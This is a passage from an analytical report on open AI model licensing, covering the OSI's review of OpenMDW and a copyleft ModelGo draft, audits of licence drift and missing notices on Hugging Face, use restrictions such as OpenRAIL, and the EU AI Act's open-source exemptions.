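The OSI's reviewers had a different concern about OpenMDW. Like many open-source licences, it penalises people who sue over the licensed work. Version 1.0 ended the licence of anyone who brought a patent suit over the model, as LexBlog describes. Version 1.1 extended this to copyright, so anyone who sues claiming that the materials infringe any patent or copyright loses all rights under the licence, unless the suit responds to a corresponding one that someone else brought first.

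Programmers who think AI companies copied their code without permission are the obvious people to bring such suits. Fontana, a Red Hat lawyer, gives the example in *For Approval* (2026) of a developer who finds that a model reproduces their code and sues its publisher. The developer could then lose the right to use the model and the Python code that came with it. Fontana could not think of an OSI-approved licence that worked this way.

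Dolan defended the clause by arguing that a person should not rely on a licence to use something while asking a court to declare it unlawful. Patent suits were the realistic threat to software publishers when Apache-2.0 appeared in 2004, whereas a model publisher is more likely to face a copyright suit over training data. The developer in Fontana's example could still sue and recover damages, but would have to give up the model.

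Dolan also argued that a claim about outputs alone would not trigger the clause, because it applies only when someone claims that the model materials infringe. But a plaintiff whose lyrics or code appear in a model's outputs will often claim that the weights contain a copy, as GEMA successfully did against OpenAI in Munich. That claim would trigger the clause. It can also be more valuable than a claim about one output, because it could stop the publisher from distributing the weights, while the output claim might lead only to a filter. A plaintiff who uses the model would therefore have to drop the claim about the weights or give up the licence.

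The effect of losing the licence depends on what copyright covers. If it does not cover weights, the developer can probably keep using them, subject to any patents or database rights. The code and documentation are clearly under copyright, so the developer would have to stop copying those. The clause could therefore be most reliable for files unrelated to the lawsuit. Dolan replied that splitting the licence would let people sue over the weights while keeping the parts that go with them. That objection is reasonable for a model's configuration file, but less so for a general tool that works with other models.

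Chestek (2026), *For Approval*, raised a related problem. Suppose a publisher includes someone else's MIT-licensed package in an OpenMDW release and removes the required notices. If the package's author uses the model and sues to enforce the MIT licence, they lose the right to use the model. Dolan answered that the author keeps every right in the package, and that OpenMDW cannot replace the MIT licence on it. But he accepted that a suit claiming the release infringes the author's copyright would end the author's licence to the release. He did not want an exception for good-faith enforcement, because every plaintiff would claim to be acting in good faith.

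The reviewers looked for precedents. Several approved licences, including OSL-3.0 and version 2.0 of the Mozilla Public License, end copyright permissions after a patent suit. Simon Phipps, a former president of the OSI, wrote that he had seen no approved licence that ended anyone's rights because of a copyright claim (Phipps (2026), *For Approval*). The next day Dolan found one, the OCLC Research Public License, which ends after a suit for "intellectual property infringement", though he said he did not know the licence well. This obscure precedent shows that the OSI has approved such a term before, but not that anyone considered its effect on copyright suits.

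NVIDIA's model licence inspired the change, and Dolan argued that publishers would not release valuable models on fully permissive terms without this protection. That may be true of NVIDIA, whose earlier licence had a similar clause, but not of publishers generally. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google have released major models under MIT or Apache-2.0, neither of which ends a licence because of a copyright suit.

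The dispute also raised whether a model licence should face a different test. Smith explained that the OSI checks AI licences against both the Open Source Definition and the Open Source AI Definition. Fontana replied that the OSI's rules also require a licence to provide "software freedom", and the lawyer Luis Villa objected that the OSI has never defined that term. Dolan's reply of 29 August includes these messages. In an earlier exchange, Fontana argued that because people can also use OpenMDW for ordinary software, it should not get a looser test as an AI licence. Dolan thought that objections based on what licences ought to do about copyright enforcement were a reason to amend the OSI's criteria, not to reject OpenMDW.

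By the end of August 2026, the OSI had approved neither ModelGo nor OpenMDW. Publishers can use either without its approval, as NVIDIA does. But approval would make them easier for companies to accept, since many companies keep lists of licences their staff may use, and those lists often start from the OSI's.

### Whether copyleft can work for models

A permissive model licence can make a publisher's permission clearer, but the university wanted improvements to reach the public, and that requires copyleft. Duan drafted a copyleft ModelGo licence, first called MG-BY-OS and later MG-BY-SA ("share alike"). Berkus knew of no earlier attempt to write copyleft terms specifically for models.

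Duan withdrew the licence from review in December 2025. He doubted that it would do what people expected without a clause on distillation, but with one it probably did not meet the Open Source Definition. He also saw no reliable way to check whether someone had distilled a model. He remained interested in the idea partly because of a press report that Meta had refined a closed model, Avocado, using Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. He feared that if distillation became common enough, developers would stop releasing open models and offer their models only under service agreements that forbid distillation.

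#### The share-alike draft

Duan (2026), *Output derivatives clause*, is a revised draft published for discussion in April. It treats changes to the model as "Derivative Materials" and models distilled from its outputs as "Extracted Models". Anyone who distributes either must use the same licence and supply the model in "Preferred Adaptable Form", meaning the form people prefer for modifying, operating and using it.

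This definition settles much of the argument over source code. People use a model through its weights, and the draft excludes training datasets from the licensed materials. The company in example (c) would have to supply its fine-tuned weights to customers but could keep its legal documents private.

The draft also fits the other examples better than the GPL does. Its definition of derivative materials includes "all improvements" to the model, which covers an adapter more clearly than the GPL's wording. It counts hosting as distribution, so the company in (a) would have to offer its customers the university's weights. The company in (b) would probably have to offer its fine-tuned weights, although the draft's definition of hosting has the same flaw as MG-BY's. In (e), the company would have to release its distilled model under MG-BY-SA, with a notice that it came from the university's model.

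As written, the licence gives the university nearly everything it wanted, but the duties in (d) and (e) go beyond what copyright reserves to an owner. A supporter of the licence could answer that the company needed permission to copy the original model onto its servers, and that the university may set conditions on that permission. In comments sent to the OSI in May 2025, Duan made a similar argument about conditions on outputs. On Henderson and Lemley's account of US law, the university would still have to sue for breach of contract, because these conditions are not tied to an act that copyright reserves to the owner.

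Developers can also avoid the draft's terms without any legal argument, because it places conditions on distributing extracted models but not on distributing outputs. A company could have the university's model translate several million sentences and publish the results as a dataset. Another developer could then train a translator on that dataset without accepting the university's licence. Duan knows that this happens, and mentions that many datasets on Hugging Face do not name the model that generated them. An earlier version of the draft placed conditions on sharing outputs as a dataset, but reviewers objected that these restricted use.

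#### The comparison with databases

Chestek doubts that copyleft can work for models at all, especially when people use them for distillation or to generate training data. She compares this to copyleft on databases, citing an essay in which Luis Villa argues that databases are poorly suited to copyleft. People combine data from many places and make new works from it, so it can be hard to tell where the original ends.

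The Open Database License shows how copyleft can deal with this, though the rules become complicated. The licence distinguishes between a changed database, which must stay under the same terms, and a work made from the database, such as a printed map. A mapmaker may license the map differently, but if they improved the database to produce it, anyone who receives the map must be able to get the improved database. An equivalent rule for models would let the company sell translations on any terms but require it to share the fine-tuned weights that produced them. That is close to what the university wants in example (b).

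OpenStreetMap, a world map maintained by volunteers, has used the Open Database License since 2012, so copyleft on data is possible. But the project has had to publish guidelines on questions such as when combined datasets count as a single database. Copyleft would be even harder to apply to models, because a model distilled from ten others may contain nothing that identifies any of them, while a map derived from another can contain recognisable streets from the original.

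In replying to Chestek, Duan argued that uncertainty would do little harm in practice, because only a few commercial users would be worth suing and copyleft would catch only the most blatant copying. Chestek rejected this in *Please review revised ModelGo licenses* (2025), saying she did not want licences that relied on people ignoring them. If nobody can know when copyleft applies, an owner can extract money from companies by threatening to sue, and people who want to obey the licence will avoid the model.

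Her objection is convincing for distilled models, whose developers may not know which models produced their training data. It is weaker for fine-tuning, because a company that downloads the university's weights and continues training them knows what it started from, and anyone with both sets of weights can usually see the resemblance. Software copyleft also has unclear cases, but the GPL has worked for decades because most of the cases that matter are clear.

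#### Copyleft that starts from the data

In *The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (2025), Shanklin and colleagues proposed a licence for open-source code used as training data. Anyone who trained a generative model on the code would have to release the model as open source. MG-BY-SA's condition instead passes from one model to the next.

Starting from program code has the advantage that copyright clearly protects it. However, the condition binds a developer only if training needs the copyright owner's permission. In the United States, fair use may allow training without permission, in which case the developer could ignore the licence. Owners have a stronger position under EU law, because its general exception for text and data mining does not apply to works whose owners have reserved their rights. A contextual copyleft licence could include such a reservation and waive it for developers who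 release their models.

Contextual copyleft would not help the university with any of the five examples. The university published its model's weights but kept the training text private, so nobody else is training on its data. The company in (e) does train on the model's translations, but the university probably has no copyright in them. Contextual copyleft would be more useful to programmers who object to closed coding models, which is the problem it was meant to address.

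#### A narrower licence

Berkus encouraged Duan to keep working on model copyleft. He accepted that the limits of copyright on model output might make it impossible, but wanted people to "figure that out definitively". For distillation, the limits of copyright and contract and the Open Source Definition's rule on other software already partly answer the question.

A copyleft licence that did not cover distillation would avoid most of these problems. It could define source as the weights in a form people can train further, and require anyone who hosts a fine-tuned version to offer its weights to users. The OSI has approved licences with network clauses before, so this requirement need not prevent approval. Such a licence would cover example (b), which GPL-3.0 does not cover and AGPL-3.0 may not. The EUPL is already close to such a licence, apart from the problems with its definition of source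 code and its compatibility clause.

The narrower licence would still depend on copyright or a similar right in the weights. Hosts might also avoid it by using adapters or not revealing which model they started from.

Duan also doubted the need for copyleft because people who fine-tune the most popular models on Hugging Face do so for their own purposes and send nothing back. He observed that almost all of these models have had only one upload, whereas software projects regularly combine changes from many contributors. This difference matters less than Duan suggests, because the university wants other people to be able to use the company's improved model. A legal translation model would be useful to them as a separate file, so the university does not need to merge the improvements into its own model.

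It is doubtful that companies would accept a copyleft model licence. A company that wanted to keep its fine-tuned model private could instead start from one of the many capable models under Apache-2.0. The GPL spread partly because programs such as Linux and GCC were good enough that companies used them despite its conditions. For a copyleft model licence to spread the same way, a developer would have to be willing to release a model under it that companies wanted as much.

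## What the gaps mean for the governance of open models

People who want to govern open models expect licences to record who made a model, carry conditions from one version to the next and discourage harmful uses. EU lawmakers also rely on licences to decide which publishers get lighter duties. Software licences do some of these jobs badly, but only partly because they lack clauses on machine learning.

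### Terms that disappear between models and applications

Jewitt and colleagues built their rule engine to measure "licence drift", the loss of licence terms as developers turn datasets into models and models into applications. In April 2025 they collected records of about 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models from Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, for Python files that mention any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They kept only files with commands that load or run a model, excluding those that just mention one in a comment, which left about 140,000 software projects.

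They then compared each model's licence with the licence of the project that uses it. The rule engine found a conflict in 128,568 of 362,424 of these links, or 35.5%. In 84.9% of the conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, usually with use restrictions, and the project had a permissive licence such as MIT. Non-commercial licences accounted for most of the rest. Copyleft models in permissive projects made up only 1.3% of the conflicts, partly because few models are copyleft.

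The 35.5% figure shows how rarely projects repeat a model's terms, but it is not a rate of licence violations. The audit counts any program that calls a model by name. Such a program usually downloads the weights from Hugging Face when it runs, so the project contains no copy of them. A student who writes a ten-line script to load a Llama model can release the script under the MIT licence without relicensing the model, because the MIT licence covers only the script. Jewitt and colleagues accept that an application's code can have a different licence from the model, but they think the application must still include the model's terms. That is right for a project that distributes the weights, but doubtful for one that only refers to the model by name.

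The result also depends heavily on the compatibility rules used. Only 3.2% of the links between models and projects conflict under a table from the EU's licensing tool, and 1.1% under one from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues say these figures are low because the older tables do not cover licences written for machine learning. This is plausible, but it means that the headline figure depends largely on one team's reading of those licences.

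Even so, the audit is evidence against blaming software licences for the lost conditions, because most of the lost terms came from licences drafted for models. The OpenRAIL-M licences, the best known of these, expressly mention hosting and distillation and require anyone who distributes a model to pass on its restrictions. Developers who dropped those terms could not complain that the licence failed to address machine learning. The rule engine could also suggest a compatible licence for the project in 86.4% of the conflicts, so compliance was usually possible.

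Unclear law matters more between datasets and models, where the audit found licence conflicts in 17.5% of 79,667 links. In the largest group of conflicts, developers had trained permissively licensed models on share-alike datasets. A dataset's share-alike terms apply to a model only if the model counts as an adaptation of the dataset, and courts disagree about whether weights contain their training data. Clearer dataset licences could help, but only if training needs the owner's permission.

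### Missing notices on permissive models

Permissive licences leave much less doubt about notices. Under MIT, Apache-2.0 and the similar BSD-3-Clause, anyone who passes on copies has to include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether the necessary text exists. They started from 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and traced chains from a dataset to a model trained on it, and then to a GitHub application that uses the model. In 28,724 chains, all three had one of these licences. The researchers scanned the files of each dataset, model and application for the licence text and for a copyright notice naming an owner:

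| | Number examined | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large publishers did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both.

The researchers call this "permissive washing" and warn that users may have no dependable permission without the licence text. That goes too far for most users, because a publisher who labels a model "MIT" has publicly announced its terms and would have trouble suing someone who relied on the label. The licences also only require people to keep notices that came with the work. If the publisher wrote none, a user who adds the standard licence text has done about as much as anyone could. The practical loss is that people who receive the model later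 may not know whom to credit.

The table also exaggerates the contrast between models and software. The audit took a model's licence from its label but an application's licence from a scan of its files. An application therefore entered the comparison only if the scan had found a permissive licence, which made it likely to pass the test for licence text. A fairer comparison is the share with no separate licence file, which was 93.4% for models and 39.8% for applications. That gap is still wide, and licence wording can't explain it because both groups use the same licences.

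Jewitt and colleagues point to the design of GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub presents a project as a set of files, and developers expect one of them to be the licence. Hugging Face asks publishers to name a licence in the header of the model card, and most don't include the text as well. Hugging Face could probably fix much of the problem without a new licence by adding the standard text whenever a publisher names one.

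The audit also checked 2,104 links in the chains from a fully documented model to an application, and the application repeated the model's copyright notice in only 121 of them (5.75%). This is weaker evidence of violations, because an application that fetches a model without containing a copy of it has no duty to repeat the notice. The researchers also searched for the exact words of each notice, so they would not have counted a credit worded differently. Because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face name their training datasets, the chains cover a small and possibly untypical part of the site.

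### What reaches the user of a hosted model

People who use a hosted model may never receive its licence notices, even when everyone follows the licence. Suppose the university releases its model on Hugging Face under Apache-2.0, with a licence file and a notice that names the university and its funder. A hosting company downloads the model with both files and sells access to it through a programming interface. A software firm uses that interface in a customer-service program that answers its customers' questions. The hosting company has the notices, but the firm and its customers don't, because they never received a copy of the model.

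The model's name may reach the software firm even when the notices don't, because hosting companies advertise well-known models and the firm has to specify which one it wants. The firm's own customers usually see only the firm's brand, as Cursor's did at first with Composer 2.

In this case the missing clause matters, and several publishers have supplied one, as Moonshot did with its display condition for Kimi K2. Recent Llama licences require a "Built with Llama" notice for a product or service that contains the model, though the notice can appear on a related website or in the documentation. OpenRAIL-M counts hosting as distribution, so a hosting company must include the use restrictions in its customer agreements and tell customers that they apply.

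These clauses bind the hosting company more securely than anyone after it. The software firm never receives the weights and may never have seen the OpenRAIL licence, so only its contract with the host obliges it to follow the restrictions. The firm's customers are bound only through their own contract with the firm. If either company leaves the restrictions out of its contract, the people affected cannot easily notice, because they cannot inspect the model that answers them.

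Hosting companies handle every request and can close an account, whereas publishers of open weights often lack any means of detecting misuse, as Chae and colleagues note. A hosting company can also forbid harmful uses of a model that came under an open-source licence, because neither Apache-2.0 nor GPL-3.0 controls the terms on which a company sells access to its servers. The same gap lets the company keep its improvements private.

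Sites that distribute model weights have less control over them after a download. Chae and colleagues suggest that these sites could still remove models linked to repeated misuse and require people to acknowledge safety information before downloading. Removal would stop new downloads from that site but would not affect existing copies.

### Restrictions on harmful use

A publisher cannot use an open-source licence to forbid the use of a model for surveillance or disinformation. The Open Source Definition bars discrimination against any field of endeavour, and the Free Software Foundation's freedom 0 is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Open-source licences therefore deliberately omit use restrictions, and adding a clause that defined training or inference would not change this.

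Researchers proposed licences that restrict how a model may be used in 2018. OpenRAIL licences otherwise let people use, change and share a model freely, as long as they keep the restrictions on later versions. The licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, forbids using the model to break the law, spread verifiably false information or predict whether someone will commit a crime. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* compares 77 clauses from seven licences and sorts them into 22 types. Almost all the licences cover discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but they differ on medical and military uses.

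Meta's licence for Llama 2 combines such restrictions with commercial terms. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence, and nobody may use the model's outputs to improve a competing language model. Starting with Llama 3.1, Meta relaxed the rule on outputs. These commercial terms protect Meta from competitors and do little to prevent harm, so they need a different justification from a ban on harassment.

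#### Conflicts with open-source licences

OpenRAIL requires people to keep its restrictions, while GPL-3.0 bars additional ones. If copyright protects the weights, nobody can lawfully distribute a model made by merging an OpenRAIL model with a GPL-3.0 model. For the same reason, the university could not simply attach a use policy to its GPL-3.0 model.

Some publishers pair a permissive licence with a separate use policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues found that neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. They argue that Apache-2.0 grants such broad rights that it leaves no room for such a policy. This is convincing for the publisher's own release, since a company with permission under Apache-2.0 has no reason to look for further terms. However, Apache-2.0 lets people who modify a model set different terms for their modifications, so a company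 that fine-tunes the university's model could attach use restrictions to its own changes.

Chae and colleagues propose revising Apache-2.0 for models and attaching a use policy to it. Such a licence would remove the contradiction, but it would not meet the Open Source Definition.

#### The case for restrictions in licences

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) argue in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* that legislation alone is too slow to deal with new models. They also think a publisher may know about weaknesses that a general law cannot anticipate. Their example is a translation system with a high error rate, which is harmless for recreation but dangerous for medical or legal documents.

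The university might be in this position and forbid people to use its model on contracts. But OpenRAIL restrictions also apply to later versions of a model, so the ban would cover the company in example (b), which fine-tunes the model on legal documents to make it better at them. A restriction based on a model's errors would need an exception for versions that no longer make them. A warning in the model card would give a careful user most of the same protection.

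Licence restrictions may persuade a cautious developer to release a model they would otherwise withhold, even if the developer never enforces them. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had released projects under responsible-AI licences, and who wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it. The interviews cannot show how often restrictions lead to a release, because there were only four and all the developers had already chosen these licences.

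McDuff and colleagues also expect restrictions to deter companies, whose legal teams check the terms of what they use. Restrictions are likely to deter an established company considering a questionable product, but much less likely to deter someone running a fraud from a private computer, who is already ignoring more serious laws.

#### The case for leaving harm to the law

Many restrictions forbid conduct that is already illegal, so they add only a possible legal claim by the publisher. Others go beyond the law, and so let a company or a research group set rules for people in every country. Chae and colleagues, who favour use policies, cite Klyman's criticism that developers set these rules unilaterally and inconsistently. On this view, restrictions are justified only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong.

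A law can also bind people who never accepted a licence. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the ban also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material if the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. The ban applies whether or not copyright protects the model's weights.

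The same example gives some support to McDuff and colleagues. When Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, its licence already forbade people to use the model to exploit minors or harass others, more than four years before the EU's specific ban took effect. But the licence gave the people in the images no rights of their own. Only the publisher could enforce it, so they had to rely on existing laws.

#### Evidence of enforcement

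McDuff and colleagues list two main remedies for breaking a use restriction: an order to stop using the model, and damages. A publisher that seeks either must first discover the misuse, which may take place entirely on a private computer. The publisher must then show that it has a right in the weights or that the user agreed to a contract. It may also have little to gain, because the person harmed is usually somebody else.

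There is very little public evidence that publishers enforce these restrictions. Chae and colleagues defend use policies partly as a way to establish shared standards where lawsuits are impractical, but they give no example of a publisher enforcing one. Meta's 2023 takedown notices concerned unofficial copies of Llama, not harmful uses of the model. Restrictions may deter misuse even without known enforcement cases, but deterrence is hard to observe, so claims about their effectiveness rest mostly on reasoning about how companies behave.

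### The EU's exemptions for open-source models

Under the EU's AI Act, the choice of licence has a legal consequence even if the publisher never sues anyone. Since August 2025, the Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that can do only a narrow task may fall outside the definition, as the university's translation model probably would. Suppose the university also publishes a general language model.

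According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider has to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

The European Union's AI Act exempts providers of models under a free and open-source licence from two documentation duties (Article 53(2)) and from the need to appoint a representative. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data a developer used or whether it respected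 copyright.

The exemptions do not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Duan and colleagues give about the same figure for pretraining a large model. An open-source licence therefore does not reduce the provider's duties for the largest open models.

#### Which terms disqualify a model

The guidelines, published in July 2025, give examples of licence terms that are compatible with the exemptions and terms that are not:

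| Licence term | Effect on the exemptions |
|---|---|
| Credit the developer and keep notices | Compatible |
| Share modified versions under the same or comparable terms | Compatible |
| Proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights | Compatible |
| Research or non-commercial use only | Disqualifies |
| No distribution of the model | Disqualifies |
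| An additional licence above a certain number of users | Disqualifies |
| A separate commercial licence for particular uses | Disqualifies |

MIT, Apache-2.0 and GPL-3.0 meet this test without mentioning machine learning. Llama 2's licence fails because of its threshold of 700 million users, and Kimi K3's probably fails because it requires some companies to make a commercial agreement. For this purpose, old software licences work better than several licences that publishers wrote for their own models.

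OpenRAIL licences are harder to classify. The guidelines accept safety restrictions only if they respond to a significant risk, are proportionate and use objective criteria. BLOOM's ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime fits these conditions fairly well, because such predictions can threaten fundamental rights. A general ban on breaking any law is much broader. An OpenRAIL licence might therefore qualify under the AI Act even though it fails the Open Source Definition.

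The Act also requires less disclosure than the OSI's Open Source AI Definition, under which developers must release training code and a detailed description of the data. The university could publish its general model's weights with enough documentation to use them, keep its training code private, and still qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions, even though the model would not meet the OSI's definition.

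The guidelines describe free and open-source licensing as licensing that "makes use of copyright". Read literally, this would make the exemptions useless if copyright did not protect weights, since no licence on them could make use of it. The Commission is unlikely to take that position after writing rules for open models, but the wording shows that the law took a category from software without settling whether copyright, the category's legal basis, applies to models.

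AGPL-3.0 raises a smaller doubt, because the guidelines accept copyleft duties that arise from distributing a model but do not expressly discuss duties that arise from hosting one. The licence probably qualifies, since the guidelines also accept licences that require people to make improvements available on the same terms.

#### How the publisher makes money

A publisher that charges for its model loses the exemptions, even if the licence is suitable. Charging includes offering the model only on the publisher's own paid or advertising-funded platform, or making businesses pay for a model that academics can use free. Requiring users to provide personal data also counts, unless the publisher processes the data solely for the model's security. The publisher may sell optional support or extra tools, as long as people can use the model without them.

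None of the guidelines' examples quite matches a university that releases a model under AGPL-3.0 and sells companies a different licence. Businesses can use the free version, but some will pay to avoid its copyleft duty to share source code. This is probably still compatible, because commercial use does not require payment. The Commission might disagree, but its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

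Governments and international bodies use licences to define other categories, such as digital public goods. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies open software, data and other resources that support development goals. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how the alliance's standard could apply to AI. In its foreword, Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, notes that the alliance has not yet recognised any AI system under the standard. A licence cannot supply data, computing power or expertise, and Marwala adds that people who lack any of these may be unable to use even an openly licensed system.

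### Hosted and modified models under the AI Act

The AI Act covers hosting much more directly than software licences do. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider places a model on the market when it first offers it in the EU through a download, a programming interface, a cloud service or a chatbot. Even internal use can count if it is essential to a service for other people or affects individuals' rights. Andrš (2026) likewise warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house does not necessarily keep it outside the Act.

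If the university uploads its general model to Hugging Face, the university, not Hugging Face, is the provider. A company that hosts the model unchanged, as in example (a), does not normally take over the university's duties for the model, though it may have separate duties for the product it builds. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU, so a university in Texas would be in the same position if it made the model available in Europe.

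Fine-tuning makes a company the provider of a new model only if it changes the original significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the university used 10²⁴ operations, the company would need to use more than about 3.3 × 10²³. Fine-tuning on a collection of legal documents would normally take far less, so the company in example (b) would not have a provider's duties for its improved model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test.

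Cursor's Composer 2 probably exceeds the European Commission's threshold for treating a company that modifies a model as a provider. The threshold is a third of the computing used to train the original model. By Cursor's figures, its own training used about three times as much computing as the Kimi base, or nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor would have to document its changes and summarise the data it added. The open-source exemptions would not apply, because Cursor offers the model only as a hosted service and does not publish its weights.

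Because the test measures computing, it avoids several problems that arise under the GPL. It applies in the same way whether a company ships an adapter, a file of differences or a complete set of weights. A company that distils a new general-purpose model, as in a larger version of example (e), is the provider of that model whether or not copyright connects it to the original. But the Act would not give the university what it wanted from copyleft, because providers can keep their improved weights private, although they must supply documents and a public summary of training content.

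The open-source exemptions can also leave companies with less information about the models they use. Providers normally give these companies documentation that includes acceptable-use policies and details of the training data. The provider of an exempt model must publish information about how to use it and what its limits are, but does not have to prepare the full set of documents. The companies then depend more on the model card.

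#### Changes in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment delays deadlines for high-risk systems, adds prohibitions and gives the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that it rolled back nothing already in force. If so, the open-source exemptions, which had applied since August 2025, remain available.

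A more immediate change for publishers came on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

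A publisher that wrongly claims an open-source exemption now risks a fine, even if nobody sues over its licence. The Commission has begun questioning companies, but its November inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Those inquiries give publishers little indication of how strictly the Commission will interpret an open model's licence terms.
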